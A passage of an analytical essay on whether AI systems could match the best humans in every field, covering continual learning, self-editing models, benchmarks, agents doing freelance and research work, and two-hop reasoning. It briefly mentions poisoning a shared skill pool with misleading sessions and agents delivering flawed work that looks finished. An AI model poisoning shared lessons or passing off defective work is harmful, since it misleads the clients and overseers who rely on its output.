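Some researchers want to drop the distinction between training a model and using it. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues propose a design called Hope, which adds blocks that keep updating at different rates while the model is in use. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, while the slow ones keep it for longer.

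Researchers tested Hope on translation into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages its original training had not covered. An ordinary model that learned from its context did well on each language separately, but when it had to learn one after the other, its performance fell almost to where it had been before it saw either. Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence and did nearly as well on them as the ordinary model had on each language separately. This is good evidence that the design reduces forgetting, although learning two languages is a much smaller test than learning on the job for two years.

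Its successor, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), adds a period of sleep in which the model stops taking in new material and moves recent lessons from fast blocks to slower ones. It stores these lessons in previously unused weights so that it can leave the old weights unchanged. Then it "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on it. On SEAL's reading test, the best version scored 48.9 percent for single passages and 46.2 percent for 200 together, compared with 46.7 and 43.2 for SEAL. Dreaming accounted for most of the improvement, since the model scored only 35.7 and 36.2 without it.

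The same paper reports 80 percent on a set of visual puzzles, compared with SEAL's 72.5 percent, but the test had only eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues made five attempts at each, so if the later team did the same, it got 32 attempts right to SEAL's 29.

In November 2026, several groups had models edit their own weights directly instead of training them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that studied its own mistakes in mathematics and rewrote the weights behind them. Its best edit made it 6.6 points more accurate on 490 new problems. The model submitted three edits and withdrew five in the main series of eight sessions, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or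 damaged themselves.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did let the edits accumulate. Over five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of problems rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent. *Self-WSP* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such gains. A model with 0.8 billion weights raised its score on one mathematics test about fivefold by editing itself, but a search through random edits did equally well. The edits are therefore probably releasing an ability the model already had, whereas a copy learning on the job has to acquire something new.

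Developers could send a useful edit to every copy with the same weights. But if each copy keeps changing its own weights as it works, 10,000 copies would become 10,000 different models after a month, which are harder to average or merge. So the designs that learn best alone may make sharing harder, unless the copies return to a common set of weights every night.

### Robot arms that share a lesson

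Pooling can work well for robots, though the result can be narrow. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported an experiment in which 6 to 14 robot arms practised picking up objects. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts over two months, and the researchers used the combined data to train one network that could guide any of them. A single arm working at the same rate would have needed 12 to 28 months to make as many attempts.

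Small differences between the arms, such as camera position, made the combined data more useful. But all the arms were doing the same job, so pooling their data saved months only on learning to pick things up. Other skills have needed new data. As Patel points out in his December essay, developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He argues that the robots' hardware is already good enough, since a person with very little practice can do useful work by operating a robot remotely. If so, a larger fleet makes up for slow learning by collecting more examples, and its owner has to pay for every robot.

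### Secrets and shared mistakes

Even if networks could absorb every lesson perfectly, clients might not let them. Suppose a copy negotiating for one company learns that a certain buyer always gives way on price in the last week. The lesson is valuable because competitors don't know it, and the company would object strongly if other copies used it for a rival the next day. Developers can delete such a lesson from a skill library, but it is much harder to find and remove once it has spread through a model's weights. Keeping each client's lessons in a separate expert, as FlexOlmo does with private data, avoids that problem, but copies working for other clients then can't use those lessons.

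Pooling also spreads mistakes. If 10,000 copies each use a faulty skill 20 times a day, and the skill spoils one task in a hundred, they will spoil 2,000 tasks a day. One person with the same bad habit would spoil one task every five days. A malicious client could also create faulty lessons by feeding misleading sessions into the pool.

A developer can try a new skill on 100 copies first, which in this example limits the damage to 20 tasks a day. People can also review the changes. The self-editing researchers want a person to approve every model that has changed itself, The Rio Times reports, and Trajectory's founders insist that people control retraining. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that sharing a skill takes days or weeks instead of being immediate, as Kurzweil has it, though this is still much faster than training a new generation of doctors.

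### Does continual learning need a breakthrough?

Patel wrote in June 2025 that he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current language models. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that the lack of this ability was a major obstacle. The article contrasts them with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that his company already had some evidence on the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel about many of the points in the June essay.

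Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by resetting a few little-used units as it goes. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that no amount of training in advance would be enough, because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always need updating.

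The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of learning. Copies can already share lessons that someone can write down, and developers can retrain a model on tasks with answers that a program can check. But Patel's editors learned mostly by noticing small things about his audience and his taste, and none of the experiments above comes close to testing that kind of learning.

By December 2025, Patel expected progress to be gradual. He predicted that a lab would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He didn't expect the first company that made progress to get far ahead, because its rivals would soon figure out how the feature worked and copy it.

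## Can one system match the best human in every field?

Developers can train a wide range of skills into a machine before deployment, without continual learning. As of late 2026, this has produced models that answer difficult questions in more subjects than any person has mastered. But none of them matches the best human in every field. They are still weak at some things most people find easy, and they fail at many whole jobs even when they seem to have most of the required skills.

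### Exams that no single person could pass

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a search engine. On the larger set these questions come from, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the right field scored 65 percent. Equally well-trained people from other fields scored 34 percent, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25 percent, so a chemist's expertise helps very little with biology. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond.

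Humanity's Last Exam is much broader, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. One requires translating an ancient inscription, and another is about the tendons of hummingbirds. The exam includes only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent without tools. That would be a poor score for a panel with an expert in every subject, but no individual is likely to come close to it.

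FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that a model it released in September 2026 scored 98 percent. Few mathematicians could do well on the problems far from their own branch of the subject.

The most extreme contrast between strong and weak skills is between mathematics and writing. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to 76,000. In the same issue, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. Training has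 improved writing less, probably in part because a program can check a proof or an exam answer but not whether an essay is good.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests models with small computer games that have no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

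OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, using software with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context as it plays. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares models on its own standard software. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that software, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The model was the same in both cases, so the better software raised the score by about 37 points. Developers trying to build a system with broad coverage may therefore be able to fix some weaknesses without a new model. But 62.7 percent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other models, and it is well below what people can do.

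Physical skill is harder to compare. Kurzweil counted moving through the physical world as part of human intelligence, and robots have only recently begun to do useful work with general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is about 40 errors per 1,000 parts. Sorting is one of the simpler manual jobs, and a machine that matched the best human in every field would have to equal the best surgeons and violinists too.

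### Full marks in maths, none for memory

A test that covers many abilities makes the gaps easier to see. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper takes ten abilities from a theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests and scores each one out of 10.

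| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a text, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list | 2 | 4 |
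| Long-term memory storage | Applying a past correction unprompted | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The profile is jagged, with ability far above most people's in some areas and far below it in others. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, so several of these scores are certainly out of date. Storing memories, which scored zero, is the most persistent weakness because continual learning is still unsolved.

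A model only has to match a well-educated adult to get ten points, and that is far below peak skill. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025, but a year later Mowshowitz still thought AI writing was bad. Both judgements can be right, because most well-educated adults don't write very well.

The total is an average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being adequate at everything, and compares ways of combining the scores. If each score x is a fraction between 0 and 1, then for any exponent p the combined score is

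((x1^p + x2^p + … + x10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, low scores count for more, and GPT-5 falls from 57 percent to 49 while GPT-4 falls from 27 to 15. As p approaches 0, both models fall to zero, because a single score of zero is then enough to make the average zero. The best choice of p depends on the work, since a model with no lasting memory can do very well in an exam but would be a very bad family doctor.

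Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is a stricter test than their total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities, so a model with one serious weakness fails however high its average.

### Why exactly human-level AI may never exist

A scale that stops at 10 also doesn't show how far a model has passed the human level. Suppose a machine matches the world chess champion nine years before its memory matches an ordinary person's. If its chess rating rises by 45 points a year, the rate Kurzweil observed before Kasparov's defeat, it will be 405 points ahead of the champion by the time its memory catches up. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player.

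The same should happen with other skills, as long as they improve at different times and don't stop at the human level. By the time the last skill reaches that level, many others will be far past it. So a machine exactly at the human level in everything may never exist.

Uneven abilities make Kurzweil's conclusion easier to reach in one way. If machines are much better at some skills than others, the first one to match an ordinary person in every skill would already be much better than that person overall, even without a computer's speed or easy copying.

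Some skills have a ceiling. A transcript of a speech, for example, can't be better than perfect. A more serious problem is that the last skill machines acquire might be one that most jobs depend on, and until then much of their lead in other skills would be hard to use. Matching the best human in every field would take even longer, because it requires peak skill in each one.

### Do skills get in one another's way?

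All of a network's skills share the same weights, so training one skill can either improve another, which researchers call transfer, or harm it, which they call interference. The slopes from the first section determine which of these happens. If g1, g2 and so on are the slopes for the skill in training, and h1, h2 and so on are the slopes for another skill, a small training step with learning rate η changes the other skill's loss by about

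−η × (g1h1 + g2h2 + …)

Suppose a network has two weights, the slopes of its French loss are −4 and −2, and the learning rate is 0.01. One step of French training raises the weights by 0.04 and 0.02. If the slopes of the Spanish loss are −3 and −1, that loss falls by 0.14, although the step used no Spanish data. If the slopes of the chess loss are 2 and −1, that loss rises by 0.06.

Interference should be milder in larger networks, which have more ways to improve at chess without changing the weights they use for French. The merging experiments described earlier support this, because larger models merged better and the weight changes for different skills were nearly at right angles. If the slopes for two skills were at right angles, the sum in the formula would be zero, and the skills would neither help nor harm each other.

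Developers can also reduce interference by routing tokens to separate experts, as FlexOlmo does. The combined model beat its specialists at general knowledge, but combining many skills still left it slightly worse at mathematics than the mathematics specialist.

### Proteins and laundry

If being general makes a system even slightly worse in a field, that can be enough for it to lose to the best specialist. Some researchers think developers should stop trying to build one system that does everything. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

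Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this argument, saying that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues are right about real people, but their point does little to weaken Kurzweil's claim, because matching the best humans in every field is less ambitious than it sounds if they are as limited as Carlsen is at chess.

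Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a program might look into two of three boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, and then guess what is in the third. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the third box contains a 0 half the time, whatever the other two contain, so every method of guessing does as well as tossing a coin. A method can do better only if the world has patterns and the method suits them.

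The theorem is a good objection to the idea of a machine that can solve every conceivable problem, but matching the best human in every field requires only the skills that people have. Those skills have much in common. Chemistry, medicine and statistics all use arithmetic, logic and written language, so a method that works for one may well work for the others.

Their argument from limited resources is better. A developer with a fixed budget should get a better result on one task by spending everything on it than by dividing the money among many. The strongest example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and became so accurate through training and a design made for that one problem. They doubt that a system that could also fold laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it contained specialised parts. But by allowing that exception, they concede most of what Kurzweil's argument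 requires, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine's skills are stored in one set of weights or several.

The budgets are also rarely equal. A general model has far more customers than a specialised one, so its developer can spend much more on it. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4, a general model, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With better instructions and worked examples, it answered 90.2 percent correctly. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, had scored 86.5 percent.

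In programming, too, a general model overtook a specialised one. OpenAI built a special version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with hand-written strategies for choosing which solutions to submit, and it scored 213 points. The later o3 model scored about 396 on the same problems without those strategies. This suggests that a specialist's lead may not last long when general models are improving quickly. It doesn't refute the argument about equal budgets, because a specialised version of o3 might have done better still.

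General models haven't made AlphaFold or the best chess programs obsolete, but they can use such programs as tools. The most likely route to coverage may therefore be a general model that does most of the work itself and passes the rest to specialised programs. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills instead of by how many it has. A machine that could learn any skill in an afternoon would have almost full coverage, but building one would require solving the problem of continual learning.

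### Thirty-eight jobs out of 240

Answering questions about a field is easier than doing its work. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

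The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent, when the test came out in October 2025. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36 percent. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple web graphics.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results for newer models. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects (38), compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the increase to July 2026 and gives a figure of 16.1 percent. The best current rate may be higher, because the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has no score for Astra or for Claude Fable 5.2,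 which PYMNTS reports as the leader on a well-known index of model ability.

Some of the improvement came from the test conditions. The original agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. It also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work.

Nobody could do all 240 projects alone, so Fable 5's 15 percent is better than it sounds. The projects fall into 23 categories, averaging about ten projects each. A freelancer who could do everything in one average category and nothing in the others would complete about 4 percent of the set. Fable 5 may therefore already beat most individual freelancers on the whole set, but it would complete far fewer projects than a team with one freelancer from each category.

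Missing skills are a more likely explanation than small errors for why agents with so many skills fail at most of these jobs. Small errors can add up, since an agent that met each of ten independent requirements 83 percent of the time would complete only about 16 percent of projects. But longer projects usually have more requirements, so if small errors were the main cause, the success rate should fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that it stayed flat or rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

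Checking the work is one of the skills they lack. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a crude, malformed 3D model. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed. When the center tried an AI agent as the judge, the agent passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that people accepted.

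Even a perfect score would not show that a system could do every kind of work, because the test leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions.

### Two rejected papers

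Research is much less well defined than freelance work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to be reliable. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

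The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the surrounding software. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This was better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

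The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both wrote papers that were hard to follow and exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant automatic rejection.

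The simplest explanation is that the agents had every skill except research judgement, which better training might supply. But each agent could also send its drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later raised. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish a general conclusion. The researching agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The system as a whole seems to have had some of the necessary judgement without using it where it was needed, and adding more skills wouldn't fix that. Kirgis and colleagues are rightly cautious about the reviewer, though, because it never recommended acceptance and might have rejected good papers too.

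Criticism did improve results in the freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety. It may have helped there because a client's instructions describe the finished work, so an agent can correct the faults one by one, whereas a researcher who learns that an experiment can't answer the question has to think of a different experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that a new committee would reject about half the accepted papers. Still, bad luck is unlikely to explain scores this low from people who had spent months on the same questions. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

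Newer models may do better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

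## Does expertise from many fields in one system lead to new results?

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions only from AI research. If Kurzweil is right, a machine with expertise in many fields should also make discoveries that require knowledge of several fields and that a specialist in any one of them would miss. Human science gives some idea of how much there is to find, because people have long had to divide knowledge among specialists.

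### Climbing up the giants

A chemist can't hand over her knowledge the way a company can sell a factory, so whoever replaces her has to spend years acquiring it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that this makes innovation harder as knowledge accumulates, because researchers have more and more to learn before they can build on earlier work.

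In Jones's model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the breadth of her expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in her area. If the depth doubles and she studies for the same number of years, her expertise can be only half as broad. Studying for longer leaves her fewer years for inventing. With narrower expertise, she also needs more colleagues to turn an idea into something that works.

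Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and used a public records website to find the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to change technical fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

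Inventors start at nearly the same age whatever their field, with an average of 29 in 31 of the 36 technical categories. But average team size ranges from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones's explanation is that people will study for only a limited time, so in fields with more to learn they choose a narrower specialty and rely on bigger teams.

His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

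Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they weren't a random sample. Teams might also have grown partly because companies became more willing to list people as inventors. But team size grew in all 36 categories, and in companies, governments and other institutions, so I expect any such change to explain only part of the growth.

A language model largely escapes this burden, because a new copy doesn't have to relearn organic chemistry. This is probably the best economic argument for Kurzweil's view. But it doesn't show how many new ideas the extra breadth would produce, because Jones's model assumes that broader knowledge brings more ideas without measuring how many.

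### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986, Don Swanson, who taught at a library school, found a medical idea that nobody seems to have published before. In people with Raynaud's disease, the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Swanson compared 25 articles about the effects of dietary fish oil on blood with 34 articles about how similar changes in blood might help Raynaud's patients. The two groups did not cite each other, but together they suggested that fish oil might help.

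Researchers at Albany Medical College then tried it, randomly assigning 32 patients to take either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In a letter to the journal that had published his analysis, Swanson quoted their early conclusion that the supplements might improve tolerance to cold and delay the narrowing of the vessels. A trial of 32 people can't settle much, but the idea was clearly worth testing.

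The story supports Kurzweil because both halves of the discovery were already published, and anyone who had read both could have connected them. It supports him less on the need for peak skill, since Swanson wasn't a leading expert on fish oil or on blood vessels. He read widely and deliberately looked for articles that belonged together. A machine might do that very well long before it matched the best human in either field.

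### What 17.9 million papers cite

One striking case doesn't show that unusual combinations usually succeed. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee, Jones and colleagues, 2013) studied the question using 17.9 million research papers.

They looked at which journals appeared together in the same reference lists. To find out how often each pair would appear by chance, a program shuffled the citations among all the papers, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. The team then calculated a z score for each pair of journals:

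z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, but actually appear together 50 times, their z score is −5. A negative score means the pair is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

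The researchers used each paper's median z score to measure how conventional its references were overall, and its 10th-percentile score to see whether they included some unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 percent for citations eight years after publication.

| References overall | Includes unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
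| Less conventional | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

The most successful papers were very conventional but had a few unusual references. Impact peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, so papers that drew on distant fields throughout tended to do worse than those that added something unfamiliar to solid conventional work. This suggests that a machine would need depth in one field at least as much as breadth across all of them.

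These figures come from published papers, so they leave out the combinations that researchers tried and discarded because they led nowhere. Citations also measure attention rather than correctness, and a reference to another field may have contributed nothing to the result. The figures therefore don't show that a machine could double its success rate by adding a reference to an unrelated field.

Papers by teams were more likely to have unusual pairs in their references, which appeared in 36.1 percent of papers by one author, 39.8 percent of papers by two and 49.7 percent of papers by three or more. Bigger teams' papers were no less conventional overall. Human teams therefore already recover some of what people lose by specialising, and a machine with expertise in many fields has to beat those teams, not just lone specialists. These data don't show how much the teams leave undiscovered.

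### Five billion pairs

There are 499,500 ways to choose two fields out of a thousand (1,000 × 999 / 2), and about 166 million ways to choose three. If each field had only 100 findings, a machine could pair a finding from one field with a finding from another in about 5 billion ways (499,500 × 100 × 100).

Writing something about every pair would be surprisingly easy. In the earlier estimate, the hardware that trained a large model could generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. At 200 tokens a pair, it would get through all 5 billion in two days. (Combinations of three findings would take about 180 years.)

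But nearly all the pairs are worthless. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a useful discovery, making about 5,000 discoveries in total, and the model judges both good and bad pairs with 99 percent accuracy. It would recommend 4,950 of the useful pairs and about 50 million worthless ones, so only about one recommendation in 10,000 would be useful. If a scientist needed a day to check each recommendation, checking them all would take 200,000 years of work.

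Better judgement would help a great deal. If the model wrongly recommended one in a million worthless pairs instead of one in a hundred, it would make only about 5,000 bad recommendations, and half of all its recommendations would be good.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, reached a similar conclusion about whole economies. In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station develops new varieties by crossing existing plants. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that economic growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by their ability to generate ideas.

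This weakens the simplest argument for combining skills, that a machine would make discoveries because it can combine anything with anything else. Such combinations are easy to produce. But breadth may also improve judgement. A physician who hears a chemist's idea for a drug may not know that the compound breaks down in water, and the chemist may not know that it has to survive the stomach. A system that knew both could reject the idea before anyone tested it in a laboratory.

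It could also skip most pairs by checking only findings that share a link, as Swanson's two literatures shared the changes in blood. Suppose each of the 100,000 findings states that one thing affects another, and that together they mention 20,000 different things. On average, five findings would start from each thing, so each finding would lead to about five others. That makes 500,000 chains of two findings, instead of 5 billion pairs. If all 5,000 discoveries were chains of this kind, a model with 99 percent accuracy would recommend about 4,950 good ones and 4,950 bad ones. Checking only these chains would reduce the number of bad recommendations as much as making the model 10,000 times less likely to recommend a bad pair.

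This method finds only links whose middle term both fields already use, preferably under the same name. An analogy between two fields, such as between the spread of a rumour and the spread of a disease, may have no such term.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Language models can fail to combine two facts that share a term, even when they can recall each one perfectly. Researchers call questions that require this two-hop questions. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that he married Yoko Ono.

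A model might correctly answer a question that combines two facts because it has read the answer somewhere, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training also included the combined question, to show the models what to do. The models were then tested on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

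Most of the models did well when they could write out their reasoning. But when they had to answer immediately, the models did no better than chance, even though they answered questions about the individual facts almost perfectly. Further experiments with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, showed that the failure depended on how the facts had been presented to the model.

| Where the two facts came from | Answering without written reasoning |
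|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, one real | About 20 percent correct |

In the last of these, the model learned, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew who had created Scala. It recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have been right roughly 64 percent of the time, but it was right only about a third as often.

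One possible explanation is that a network stores the facts in the wrong order. Signals pass through its layers once, from first to last, so the network has to identify Hay before the signals reach the layer that stores where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but this didn't help. If order had been the only problem, the original models should have succeeded about half the time, since half the pairs would have been in the right order by chance.

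They suspect the trouble arises because the network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, but learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. The internal signals for the output and the input may be too different for one to lead to the other. Writing the name down solves this because the output then goes back into the network as an input.

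Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for something very similar in a small, eight-layer network. They taught it artificial facts and some two-hop combinations of them. The network could combine two facts in a new way only if the second fact had already been the second step of another combination in training.

The combinations seem to have failed because the later layers never learned to look up facts. When the network learned a single fact, the fifth layer already had the answer, and the remaining layers only had to turn it into an output. When the network had to combine two facts, it had usually found the middle term by the fifth layer, but the remaining layers couldn't use it to look up the second fact. Zhang and colleagues got much better results on the failed combinations by passing the signals through the same layers twice, which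 returned the middle term to the layers that could look up the second fact.

Exposure during training also matters for questions in ordinary language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered single-fact questions with up to 97 percent accuracy, but got only about 1 percent right when a question required two facts, such as "When was Y's friend born?" The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. In the best of nine versions, accuracy on two-fact questions rose to 76 percent for a test group of those people but stayed at 1 percent for people who had never appeared in combined facts. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people rather than a general method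 of combining facts.

All this counts against the idea that putting knowledge of many fields into one set of weights automatically integrates it. A model may store a fact about fish oil and a fact about blood vessels without ever connecting them. It is most likely to connect them if somebody has already written about them together, in which case the connection isn't new.

But I don't think the two-hop failure is a serious barrier to discovery. The later experiments used tiny models, and Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial setup can make models look worse than they are. More importantly, current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and the failure mostly disappears when they do.

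The experiments don't test the harder problem of working out which facts to combine. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" specifies which facts to look up and in what order, but nobody asked Swanson whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients. A model that starts with cold fingers and writes out its thoughts could go on to gloves, smoking, stress, drugs or many other topics before it got to fish oil.

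### City 50337

Models sometimes combine information scattered across their training documents without being instructed to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". None of the training documents identified City 50337. Afterwards, the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

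One exact distance places a city on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually identifies its location. So the model had to combine several documents and connect the result with the geography it had already learned. The researchers made this harder by leaving out all cities within 2,000 kilometres and adding errors to the distances.

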